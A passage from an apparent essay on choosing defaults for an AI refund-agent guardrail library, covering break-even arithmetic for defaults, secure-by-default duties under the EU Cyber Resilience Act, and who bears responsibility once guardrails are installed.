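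But 34 shops also chose badly when the library made them choose. If each of those loses $500 as well, the required choice is worth only $34,000, and the break-even point falls back to 59 per cent. The result therefore depends on which bad choices people make. A shop that enters 999999 gets no protection and no false blocks, so it is about where it would have been without the library, while one that enters 10 by mistake slows down every refund. The loss from an unsuitable default also varies. A shop that sells $10 filters, for example, is still better off with a $100 limit than with none.

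Several other assumptions could reverse the result:

- The ten shops that changed the default may have chosen well. If 60 per cent of them did, the default protects 69 shops, and the original break-even point falls from 57 to 50 per cent.
- Shops probably change an unsuitable default more often than a suitable one, which also favours the default.
- A strict default can drive people away too. If 15 per cent of shops abandon the library because of it, only about 54 have a suitable limit, and the default has to suit 67 per cent of shops to break even.
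- Better help could improve the required choice. If a good example beside the error message raised the share who choose well from 60 to 75 per cent, about 64 shops would have a suitable limit, one more than with the default.

The experiment by Acar and colleagues gives some reason to take the last two seriously, because many participants gave up on Keyczar and good online examples helped M2Crypto's users.

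A single refund limit is unlikely to suit even 57 per cent of shops, because their prices and currencies differ. Failing closed at the refund tool could easily suit 90 per cent. So the same arithmetic supports requiring users to choose the limit and providing a default for failure behaviour.

### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

Some library authors will soon have less freedom to leave judgments to users. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration" that users can restore later. The only stated exception is that a manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. A general disclaimer on a library's website probably wouldn't qualify, because a library that anyone can download isn't tailor-made.

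This duty applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. The Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026) and also cover older products. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours.

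The Act covers hardware and software that connects, directly or indirectly, to a device or network, including components sold separately. Whether it covers a guardrail library depends mainly on whether somebody makes money from it.

| Who | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A company that sells the library, or gives it away to bring customers to a paid platform | A manufacturer, with the full duties |
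| Volunteers who publish it free and don't monetise it | Outside the Act |
| A foundation that gives such a project lasting support | A "steward", with lighter duties and no fines |
| A company that sells a refund agent containing the free library | A manufacturer, which must check that the library doesn't make its product insecure |
| A shop that builds an agent only for its own clerks | Probably outside, because it doesn't put the agent on the market |

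So when volunteers leave a judgment open, the company that sells the finished agent has to make it. A commercial author who leaves one open must at least give that company the information it needs to comply. A manufacturer that breaks the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It is less clear which of the seven judgments the duty covers. The Act concerns cybersecurity, so the duty probably covers credential leakage and failure behaviour. It may also cover a refund limit meant to stop attackers, but almost certainly not a list of forbidden topics. A library that won't start without a refund limit arguably counts as secure by default, because it can't issue refunds until the shop sets the limit.

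Nobody can be sure yet. The Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that the guidance isn't binding, but that the authorities enforcing the Act will probably follow it. Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported in September that the EU had not yet published any harmonised standards, the technical documents manufacturers can follow to show that they comply. The EU's scheme for attesting the security of open-source software didn't exist yet either.

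The European Union also uses adjustable defaults in the Act itself. Where automatic security updates apply, they must be on by default and easy to turn off. Products must record relevant internal activity, but users can opt out, and products may process only the data they need for their purpose. For the shop's logs, a default with a limited retention period fits these requirements better than a rule to keep everything.

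### Responsibility after installation

Volunteers may have a moral duty to supply safe defaults even if they have no legal one. Amer and colleagues argue that installing guardrails doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility, which they present as an ethical argument that goes beyond their theorem. Even perfect enforcement shows only that the system followed its rule. Somebody still had to choose that rule and has to answer for what it allows and blocks. They call it "a moral failure" to use the promise of perfect guardrails, or the impossibility of building them, as an excuse.

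If the agent gives a scalded customer bad advice, having installed a guardrail library doesn't excuse the shop. The library's author also can't just say that the medical policy was optional, because if the shop never learned that the policy existed, nobody decided to do without it.

Amer and colleagues want anyone who offers a safeguard to separate what they have proved from what they have measured and what they only expect. The refund library's developer could do this on one page. The refund limit holds exactly if every payment goes through the check. The injection classifier has a measured error rate on certain test emails. The medical policy may be a sensible draft that nobody has tried in a real shop. An integrator who reads that page will know where the shop still has work to do.

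Under this argument, people are responsible only for judgment that fits their role and abilities. This partly answers the objections that shared responsibility lets authors, integrators and end users blame one another, and that it's unfair to expect a volunteer to answer for thousands of unknown shops. A volunteer can't know what each shop sells, but does know how the checks fail and can write that down in an afternoon. Doing so seems a fair minimum even for someone the Act exempts.

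The clerk is in the weakest position. Amer and colleagues cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who are blamed when a system they barely controlled goes wrong. Amer and colleagues say an overseer needs enough information, time and authority to question or refuse the system's actions. If the shop names the clerk as approver, the library has to supply the information, and the shop has to supply the time and authority.
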